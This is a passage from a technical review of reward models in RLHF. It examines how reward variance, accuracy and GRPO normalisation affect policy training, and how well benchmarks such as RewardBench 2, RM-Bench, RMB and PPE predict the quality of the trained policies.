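Razin and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, as the initial policy and ArmoRM as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, each with a different mix of responses from the policy and from the public UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores shrunk to a thousandth on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt but removes most of the spread in scores on those prompts. They trained policies with RLOO, a method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt.

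| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the shrunken ArmoRM raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, one of the learned reward models even raised it more than ArmoRM itself, which supplied the gold reward. With longer training, the gold reward under the learned models levelled off sooner and could fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

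The team normalised each reward model's scores by dividing them by their standard deviation over 5,000 responses, ten to each of 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so each variance in the table is roughly the share that lies within prompts. About three-quarters of ArmoRM's variation is between prompts, where it can't help a policy choose a response. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't constrain the average score for each prompt, so a reward model can have a low variance on this measure partly because its prompt averages happen to differ widely.

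The team repeated the experiment in three other settings. For each setting, the table gives the correlation between properties of the six reward models and the policy's gains after one epoch. Accuracy here is the average over both kinds of response.

| Setting | Variance and learned reward | Variance and gold reward | Accuracy and gold reward | Variance plus accuracy, and gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
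| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | −0.24 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another gold model | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.73 |

Variance predicts the learned reward well. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the same improvement within a prompt raises the learned reward more when the scores there are further apart. The gold reward is the fairer test, and variance alone predicted it well only for the largest policy. Variance and accuracy together predicted it better, as the theory implies, except in the third setting, where the reward models' variances hardly differed.

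The evidence also comes from only six reward models. Across five of them, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rose together, so those five can't separate the two explanations. The case for variance as a separate cause therefore depends heavily on the sixth, which in effect provided almost no training signal on half of the prompts.

### The best teacher depends on the student

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six policies with each of four public reward models. The table shows the gains in gold reward, averaged over three runs, with each reward model's RewardBench score in brackets.

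| Policy | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) | Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

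Each of three reward models came first for at least one policy, although the differences in the first and last rows are within the variation between runs. Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for Llama-3.2-1B but the worst for the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

The experiment supports the claim that the best reward model depends on the policy, but not the claim that variance is the reason. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies but never produced the largest gain in gold reward. Training with it usually raised the learned reward most, but because it was inaccurate, little of that increase appeared in the gold reward. Accuracy on the policy's own responses predicted the gain in gold reward better than variance did. For five of the six policies, the reward model with the highest accuracy on those responses, or tied for the highest, produced the largest gain or one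 within noise of it.

The training algorithm matters too. When the team replaced RLOO with GRPO for three of the policies, Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on Llama-3.2-1B, and all four reward models ended with about the same results.

### Dividing by the spread

GRPO poses the most serious challenge to the variance argument. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives its usual formula. For a group of responses to one prompt with average reward $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$, the training signal for response $k$ is

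$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\bar r}{s+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the example with three responses, a group containing one of each gives signals of 1.22, 0 and −1.22 under the flat reward model, and 0.27, 1.07 and −1.34 under the other (ignoring $\varepsilon$). The flat model's disadvantage is gone. By the formula for the gold reward, its first step is now about 9% more effective, because it has the right order.

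In groups of two, the division gives one response 1 and the other −1 whatever the gap between them, so only their order matters, as in best-of-N. Razin and colleagues list two responses per prompt in their settings, apparently for GRPO as well as RLOO, but they used GRPO only with the public reward models. Training with the shrunken ArmoRM under GRPO would be the more direct test. The formula suggests that the shrunken model would teach about as well as the original unless its gaps were small compared with $\varepsilon$.

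Later work suggests that the division has benefits and drawbacks. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the division speeds up convergence by adapting the size of the update to the curvature of each prompt's objective. In experiments on mathematics with 1.5-billion-parameter models, dividing by each prompt's own reward spread beat both no division and division by one overall spread. The benefit appeared in the middle of training, when the spread differed widely between prompts. At 7 billion parameters, the three versions performed about the same.

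*GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Removing the division cut the share of outputs in the correct format from 76% to zero but barely changed average accuracy (30.2% to 29.3%). So when a policy is trained on several rewards, the division can affect what it learns as well as how fast it learns.

Dividing by the spread of scores within a prompt can amplify noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus a random error. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.01 within a prompt and the error has one of 0.05, true quality accounts for only about 4% of the variance in scores. Dividing by the spread gives this prompt as much influence on the policy as one where true quality accounts for nearly all the variance. In the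 paper's experiments, removing the division helped when rewards were dense and noisy, and made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a reward model with low variance makes the policy learn slowly. With the division, the policy learns at full speed, but what it learns depends on whether the tiny gaps between rewards reflect quality. In a perfectly accurate model they do, so the theory's most striking case, a perfectly accurate reward model that is useless for training, mostly disappears under GRPO.

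### Stretching the rewards

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to apply the theory in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*. Before each GRPO update, their method replaces the rewards in a group with new ones with the largest possible variance. The new rewards must stay between fixed limits, keep the same probability-weighted average and never reverse the order of two responses, though they may create ties. The team proves that the solution has at most three distinct values: the upper limit for the top responses, the lower limit for the bottom ones and one value in between.

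They trained a Pythia policy with each of two public reward models, using groups of eight responses and repeating each run four times. After the same number of steps, the policies trained with stretched rewards had a higher gold reward from ArmoRM than those trained with ordinary GRPO, on both training and test prompts. Stretching the rewards added negligible computation.

The result is weaker support for the variance theory than it appears, because GRPO cancels most of the increase in variance. For example, with equal probabilities and limits of 0 and 1, the method changes the flat model's scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 to 1, 0.53 and 0, which multiplies their variance by about 2,500. After GRPO's division, the signals are 1.20, 0.05 and −1.25, almost the same as before. The improvement must come largely from groups where the method changes the relative gaps, for example by reducing the influence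 of one extreme score. Turning scores into two or three levels may simply make GRPO less sensitive to noise. A control that capped extreme scores without maximising the variance could test this.

### Does variance explain POLAR's results?

The theory makes no assumption about where the rewards come from, so it applies to policy discriminators. Dou and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues' paper when they note that accuracy doesn't guarantee good training. But they don't report how much POLAR's scores vary among a policy's responses to the same prompt, and no other group appears to have measured this for POLAR or for the co-trained discriminators.

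POLAR-7B's scores do vary in the published examples. Excluding exact copies of the reference, their standard deviation is about 3.1 for the "strawberry" question with the short reference and 1.1 for the summary of *Dune*. But the developers wrote the candidates to differ in instructive ways, and without another reward model's scores for the same responses, we can't tell whether POLAR separates responses unusually well.

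Reward variance could plausibly matter for a reward model that needs references. If a much stronger model wrote the reference, a weak policy's attempts might all be so unlike it that they get similarly low scores. A reference closer to the policy's ability could then train the policy better than a perfect one, at least early in training.

POLAR's long training runs are some evidence against slow learning as the main cause of the gap. Low variance delays progress, so its effect should be clearest in short runs. Razin and colleagues' six-epoch runs covered about 25,000 prompts, counting repeats. Dou and colleagues' runs covered 50 times as many if they went through their 1.25 million prompts once, as their settings suggest. They also used PPO, so GRPO's division can't have hidden a difference in variance. But the two teams used different models and learning rates, so this comparison can't rule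 variance out.

Accuracy on the policy's own responses may be a better explanation. In Razin and colleagues' first experiment, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses was the most accurate of the five learned models on such responses and the least accurate on the policy's. POLAR's preference test likewise used responses from models other than the policy. POLAR's pre-training, however, included text from three of the four policies it later trained, and from snapshots of the base model behind the fourth, InternLM3-8B. The version without pre-training lacked this data, so it could match full POLAR on the preference test and still be worse at telling apart the responses of InternLM3-8B, the policy in that comparison.

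Some reward models are poor teachers for a reason other than low variance, which slows learning. Policies trained with Gadetsky and colleagues' supervised process reward model, or with the generative judge that reasoned before its verdict, learned quickly and then went wrong.

A researcher could easily test the variance explanation on POLAR's two released sizes, which have similar accuracy but produced policies of different quality when used for training. The test would draw ten responses per prompt from each of the four policies, score them with both models against the same references, and compare how much of each model's score variance falls within prompts. The explanation would gain support if POLAR-7B's advantage in this share were largest for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, where its advantage in training was also largest. Having people rank some of the same responses would show whether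 accuracy explains the pattern better.

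## How reward models are benchmarked and what the scores predict

The most reliable test of a reward model is to train a policy with it, but that is slow. Each training run in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took two days on 16 GPUs, while scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on its benchmark took about eight minutes. Developers therefore usually choose reward models by their benchmark scores. These scores predict best-of-N results well. For reinforcement learning, they separate bad reward models from decent ones but are little help in predicting which decent one will train the best policy.

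### Four benchmarks

To build a reward model benchmark, researchers collect prompts, obtain responses of different quality, decide which are better, and choose a scoring rule. The original RewardBench, from early 2024, had 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse response. Later benchmarks changed different parts of this design.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to write nearly all its responses, both right and wrong, so that reward models can't rely on recognising a stronger model's style. Earlier benchmarks often rewarded that skill, which policy discrimination teaches, because they paired a strong model's response with a weak model's. For chat, the team had GPT-4o insert factual errors. For mathematics and code, they sampled its answers until they had a right one and a wrong one.

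*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the main preference test used to evaluate POLAR, covers 49 kinds of request, mostly from real conversations. Fourteen models wrote the responses, and GPT-4 rated each on a five-point scale.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two parts. One contains votes by 6,120 users of the Chatbot Arena website. The other contains 32 responses from one model to each prompt, checked for correctness by a program or against an answer key.

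For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used mostly unpublished prompts from real users, so that reward models could not have seen them in training. Most prompts have one right response and three wrong ones.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of the labels | Main scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts | Tests, answer keys and human checks | Right answer above wrong one, in nine combinations of style |
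| RMB | About 3,200 prompts | GPT-4's ratings | Better response above one other, or above a whole list |
| PPE, votes | 16,038 pairs | Users | Agreement with the vote |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts | Tests and answer keys | Several, including the quality of the best of 32 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | Programs, language models and manual checks | Right response first out of four |

RMB's labels come from GPT-4, so POLAR's accuracy on RMB measures agreement with GPT-4, which is only a rough substitute for agreement with people. When Zhou and colleagues showed annotators a sample of RMB's pairs, the annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of those about helpfulness and 78.0% of those about harmlessness. Each paper's first author also co-authored the other paper, so RMB isn't an outside test of POLAR.

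### Chance levels and scoring rules

A reward model that guesses picks the right response in 50% of pairs but only 25% of sets of four, so scores on the two kinds of test aren't comparable. For example, suppose a reward model's scores equal true quality plus normally distributed noise, and it gets 75% of pairs right. If the three wrong responses in each set of four are equally bad, it will put the right one first in about 54% of sets.

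Each list in RMB contains one winning response and at least two losing ones. With two losers, a reward model that gives random scores puts the winner first a third of the time. A judge that compares two responses at a time and guesses must pick the winner in both comparisons, so it succeeds a quarter of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that moving from pairs to lists reduced accuracy more for generative judges than for scoring models, and this lower chance level may be part of the reason.

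RewardBench 2 gives six subjects equal weight in its average score, so the 160 prompts about following precise instructions count as much as the 495 about staying on topic. The margin of error on the smaller group is nearly 8 percentage points.

One subject, called Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Part of the score depends on whether the right answers are ranked above the wrong ones, and part on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that gives red 5, green 4 and brown 3.5 has the order right. But red scores 1 point more than green, and green only 0.5 more than brown, so the model would reward a policy more for changing its answer from green to red than from brown to green.

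### When style outweighs substance

Liu and colleagues give an example from RM-Bench about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model scored a correct explanation 4.48 and a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" 4.47. A longer version of the wrong explanation scored 4.66.

The team measured this bias by writing every response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. "Hard" accuracy covers pairs where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, "easy" accuracy covers pairs where the right one does, and "normal" accuracy covers pairs in the same style. A reward model that always rated the more elaborate style higher, regardless of content, would score 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones.

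The best model in 2024, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6%, averaging 70.1%. Its 46.6% on hard pairs was worse than random guessing. The average can also hide opposite biases. A model based on Qwen2 averaged 64.9% and SOLAR averaged 64.8%, but the first scored 34.5% on hard pairs and the second 69.4%. A developer who looked only at the average would expect them to be about equally good for training policies.

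### RewardBench 2's test of its own validity

Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark, RewardBench 2, against both main uses of a reward model. For best-of-N, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven public tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The team chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones answered so many questions correctly that the choice of answer made less difference. The correlation could be lower for a developer who selects among a strong policy's answers.

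The team then trained the same policy by PPO with 17 reward models. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu and trained on Tülu prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three built on Tülu, with reversed labels | 6.1, 21.9 and 42.0 | 38.0, 54.2 and 56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4, 71.9 and 72.9 | 56.4, 55.8 and 54.5 |
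| Two built on Tülu but trained only on other prompts | 65.6 and 66.7 | 58.5 and 57.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy, although it ranked first of the 17 at best-of-N. A model trained on reversed labels, with a score of 42.0, improved the policy more. Among the nine models in the first row, the benchmark score did not usefully predict policy performance, and the reward model with the second-lowest score produced the best policy.

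The figures in the paper give a correlation of 0.72 across all 17 runs, but this falls to 0.21 without the one reward model that scored 6.1. The benchmark can evidently detect a very bad reward model, but developers would rarely need a benchmark to do that.

The model family has a large effect. With the same preference data and training settings, a reward model built on Tülu scored 60.0 on the benchmark and raised the policy to 59.5, while one built on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 69.4 but raised the policy only to 56.4. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a Llama base model, so a difference in later training was enough to matter. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they started from, but they haven't shown that this causes the effect. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own starting model.

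The experiment used only one policy, so the rule may not hold for others. POLAR's results don't fit the rule well, because Dou and colleagues built POLAR on InternLM2.5, yet its largest gain was for a Llama policy.

### PPE's experiment with human voters

In 2024, Frick and colleagues linked benchmark scores to the judgement of real users. They trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, using a different reward model for each. The reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the highest-scoring response and a lower-ranked one formed a training pair. Chatbot Arena users then compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which and cast 12,190 votes.

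The best policy had a rating of 1216 and the worst 1172, which means users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies ended slightly below the untrained model's 1178, though within the margin of error. One of those four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B, by far the largest reward model in the test.

Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of these ratings. The team reports a correlation of 0.77, and up to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest subjects. The increase makes sense if a policy can exploit any subject in which the reward model is poor. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

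With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many measures and reported the ones that worked best, which tends to overstate how well those measures would work in a new test. Several team members had helped to build the Athene reward models, which were used to train the two best policies.

The training method probably also made accuracy a better predictor. Building DPO pairs this way uses only the order of the scores, as best-of-N does, so a reward model with low reward variance is not at a disadvantage. PPO and RLOO are harder tests because they also use the size of the score differences.

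Frick and colleagues selected reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and the small differences between their scores could easily be noise or the result of tuning for the benchmark. The negative result therefore doesn't show that RewardBench measured the wrong thing. Over the wide range of the 17 models in Malik and colleagues' experiment, RewardBench and RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97.

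### Later checks with reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues have only weak evidence for their claim that RM-Bench correlates strongly with the performance of trained policies. They used four reward models and the policies that another team had trained with them using PPO. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. That p-value implies 12 data points, presumably the four reward models on three kinds of task, which wouldn't be independent. Zhou and colleagues tested RMB only with best-of-5 selection because reinforcement learning was too slow and unstable.

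Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough check in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, repeated each run three times, and used ArmoRM as the gold reward. They chose reward models with widely different RewardBench 2 scores, so a narrow range of scores can't easily explain a weak correlation. No version of accuracy they tried had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the gain in gold reward, and some correlations were negative. They measured accuracy on the training prompts, which should have made prediction easier.

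### Errors that don't matter

Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy predicts poorly because it counts all errors equally. If a response scores below the policy's average, training generally makes it less likely, so it hardly matters whether the reward model ranks it above another poor response. Errors about responses the policy almost never gives also matter little.

An error in the reward model can even speed up training. Suppose the best response has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the policy gives the mediocre response much more often than the best one, training on the gold reward at first moves nearly all the probability to the mediocre response, where it can stay for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response −1 avoids this delay. The proof assumes a simple policy trained with exact gradients.

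Their harm-aware accuracy counts a set of responses as correct if

$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\{r(x,y^+),\,\bar V(x)\},$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, the $y_k^-$ are the others, and $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of responses sampled from the policy. If that average is 2, the preferred response scores 1 and the rejected one 1.5, ordinary accuracy counts an error and harm-aware accuracy doesn't. If the rejected response scores 3, both count an error.

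The new measure usually predicted gains better than ordinary accuracy did. But a reward model could get 100% on it by scoring every response in the test set below the policy's average, no matter how badly it ranked them, so developers should use it alongside ordinary accuracy.

### Ranking whole policies

*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) compares policies instead of responses. Its metric, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), needs neither a gold reward nor a training run on the reward model.

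They start with pairs of better and worse examples of behaviour. A first policy imitates the worse examples. From the better examples, they estimate how valuable an expert would consider each action. They then repeatedly multiply the probability of each action by $e^{\hat A/\alpha}$ and rescale, where $\hat A$ is the action's estimated advantage over the policy's average and $\alpha$ controls the step size. This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty. In theory, each new policy is better than the last, which gives a ranking $R$ of $K$ policies. The reward model produces its own ranking $R_i$ from the policies' average rewards at each starting point $i$, and

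$$\mathrm{PPAC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(R_i,R),\qquad \rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of starting points and $d_k$ is the difference between policy $k$'s two ranks. $\rho$ ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. With four policies in the true order 1, 2, 3, 4, a reward model that swaps the middle two at one starting point has $\rho=1-12/60=0.8$ there. If it swaps both the first two and the last two at a second starting point, $\rho$ is 0.6 there, and PPAC is the average of the two, 0.7.

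The method assumes that the better examples all come from one optimal expert and the worse ones from one other policy. This assumption fits most language-model preference data poorly, and the team tested PPAC only on grid worlds and a continuous control task. PPE included a similar measure for language models, the rank correlation between a reward model's ordering of 20 models and the users' ordering. This measure was almost uncorrelated with the results of training. However, the 20 models were separate products rather than successive improvements of one policy, so PPAC might do better.

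PPAC's approach would suit POLAR. A developer could check whether POLAR's average score rises with each successive version of a policy as the policy approaches a known target.

### Benchmarks and scores in 2026

Newer reward models have raised the scores. In the RewardBench 2 paper, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model based on Llama 3.1 has the highest average, 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. The Skywork model scored 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. On RM-Bench, GRAM-R2 reached 85.7% in 2026, compared with a best average of 70.1% in 2024.

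Researchers have responded with benchmarks for longer and more complex output. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) covers long texts, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (November 2026) covers research reports. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, which uses pairs of complete records of an AI agent's work, including its messages, tool calls and their results. Language-model judges see each pair in both orders. No reward model or judge was best in every category.

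Such tasks are probably hard for reference-based reward models. Two agents can solve a problem in different ways, and two good reports can cite different evidence, so similarity to one reference may be a poor measure of quality. Nobody outside the POLAR team appears to have published a POLAR score on any of these benchmarks.

### Adding references to existing benchmarks

Standard benchmarks don't provide reference responses, and using one of the existing responses as the reference works for only some benchmarks. Most of RewardBench 2 has one right response and three wrong ones per prompt, so using the right one as the reference leaves three responses with no ranking among them. Each PPE vote involves only two responses, so using one as the reference would leave the other with nothing to be compared against.

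RMB has enough ranked responses for Dou and colleagues to use the highest-rated one as the reference. The same GPT-4 ratings also determined the correct answer for the remaining pair. The reference therefore gives POLAR information about what GPT-4 rates highly, which an ordinary reward model doesn't receive.

PPE's correctness set is probably the best existing choice for a test that uses a reference response. Most of its prompts have at least four correct responses out of 32, so one can serve as the reference while other correct ones remain as candidates. Because the same model wrote all 32, the reference's general style reveals little about which candidates are correct. But the test would cover only tasks with a checkable answer, where the reference also supplies that answer.

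The form of the reference can change the result, as it did for POLAR-7B in the "strawberry" example. RM-Bench could measure this systematically. A researcher would use the right answer in one style as the reference, then have the reward model score a right answer in another style and a wrong answer in the reference's style. A reward model that depended too much on form would score the wrong answer higher.

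In POLAR's preference test, two ordinary reward models, Skywork-27B and InternLM2-20B, did slightly worse overall with a reference than without. Reporting the better of the two results avoids penalising them for this but doesn't show how well they could use references after suitable training.

### A fair test and its cost

A fair test would use several references per prompt, written by models that wrote none of the candidates and took no part in labelling them. The references should differ in length and layout, and some should contain errors. Researchers would then report each reward model's average accuracy and how much its accuracy varies with the reference. The test should compare POLAR with the same network fine-tuned with references but without POLAR's pre-training, an ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings, a leading public reward model, and a language-model judge that sees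 the references.

Writing three references for each of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts would require 5,595 references. A language model could write them for about 56 dollars, at an assumed one cent each, while experts paid 10 dollars per reference would cost about 56,000 dollars. A reward model of POLAR-7B's size could do the scoring in well under an hour on one GPU. Training the two comparison versions of POLAR-7B would add only about 8 GPU-hours each.

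The second part would train policies, and its design could follow *EnGRICH* (2026). *EnGRICH* kept the prompts, starting policy, training settings and number of generated responses the same, changed only the frozen reward model, and evaluated the resulting policies with judges that were not used in training. A test of POLAR should also repeat each run and, given Malik and colleagues' results, use policies from several model families.

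Testing five reward models with three policies, three times each, would take 45 runs. At 768 GPU-hours per run, that is 34,560 GPU-hours, or about $69,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Runs as long as POLAR's own would cost twice as much. Runs with smaller policies would cost less, and Shang and colleagues completed 156 runs with policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

Hamidieh and colleagues' method of combining trained policies might make some of the runs unnecessary, since their experiments included policies trained on ten public reward models. But its approximation would need to be checked for rewards that depend on a reference.
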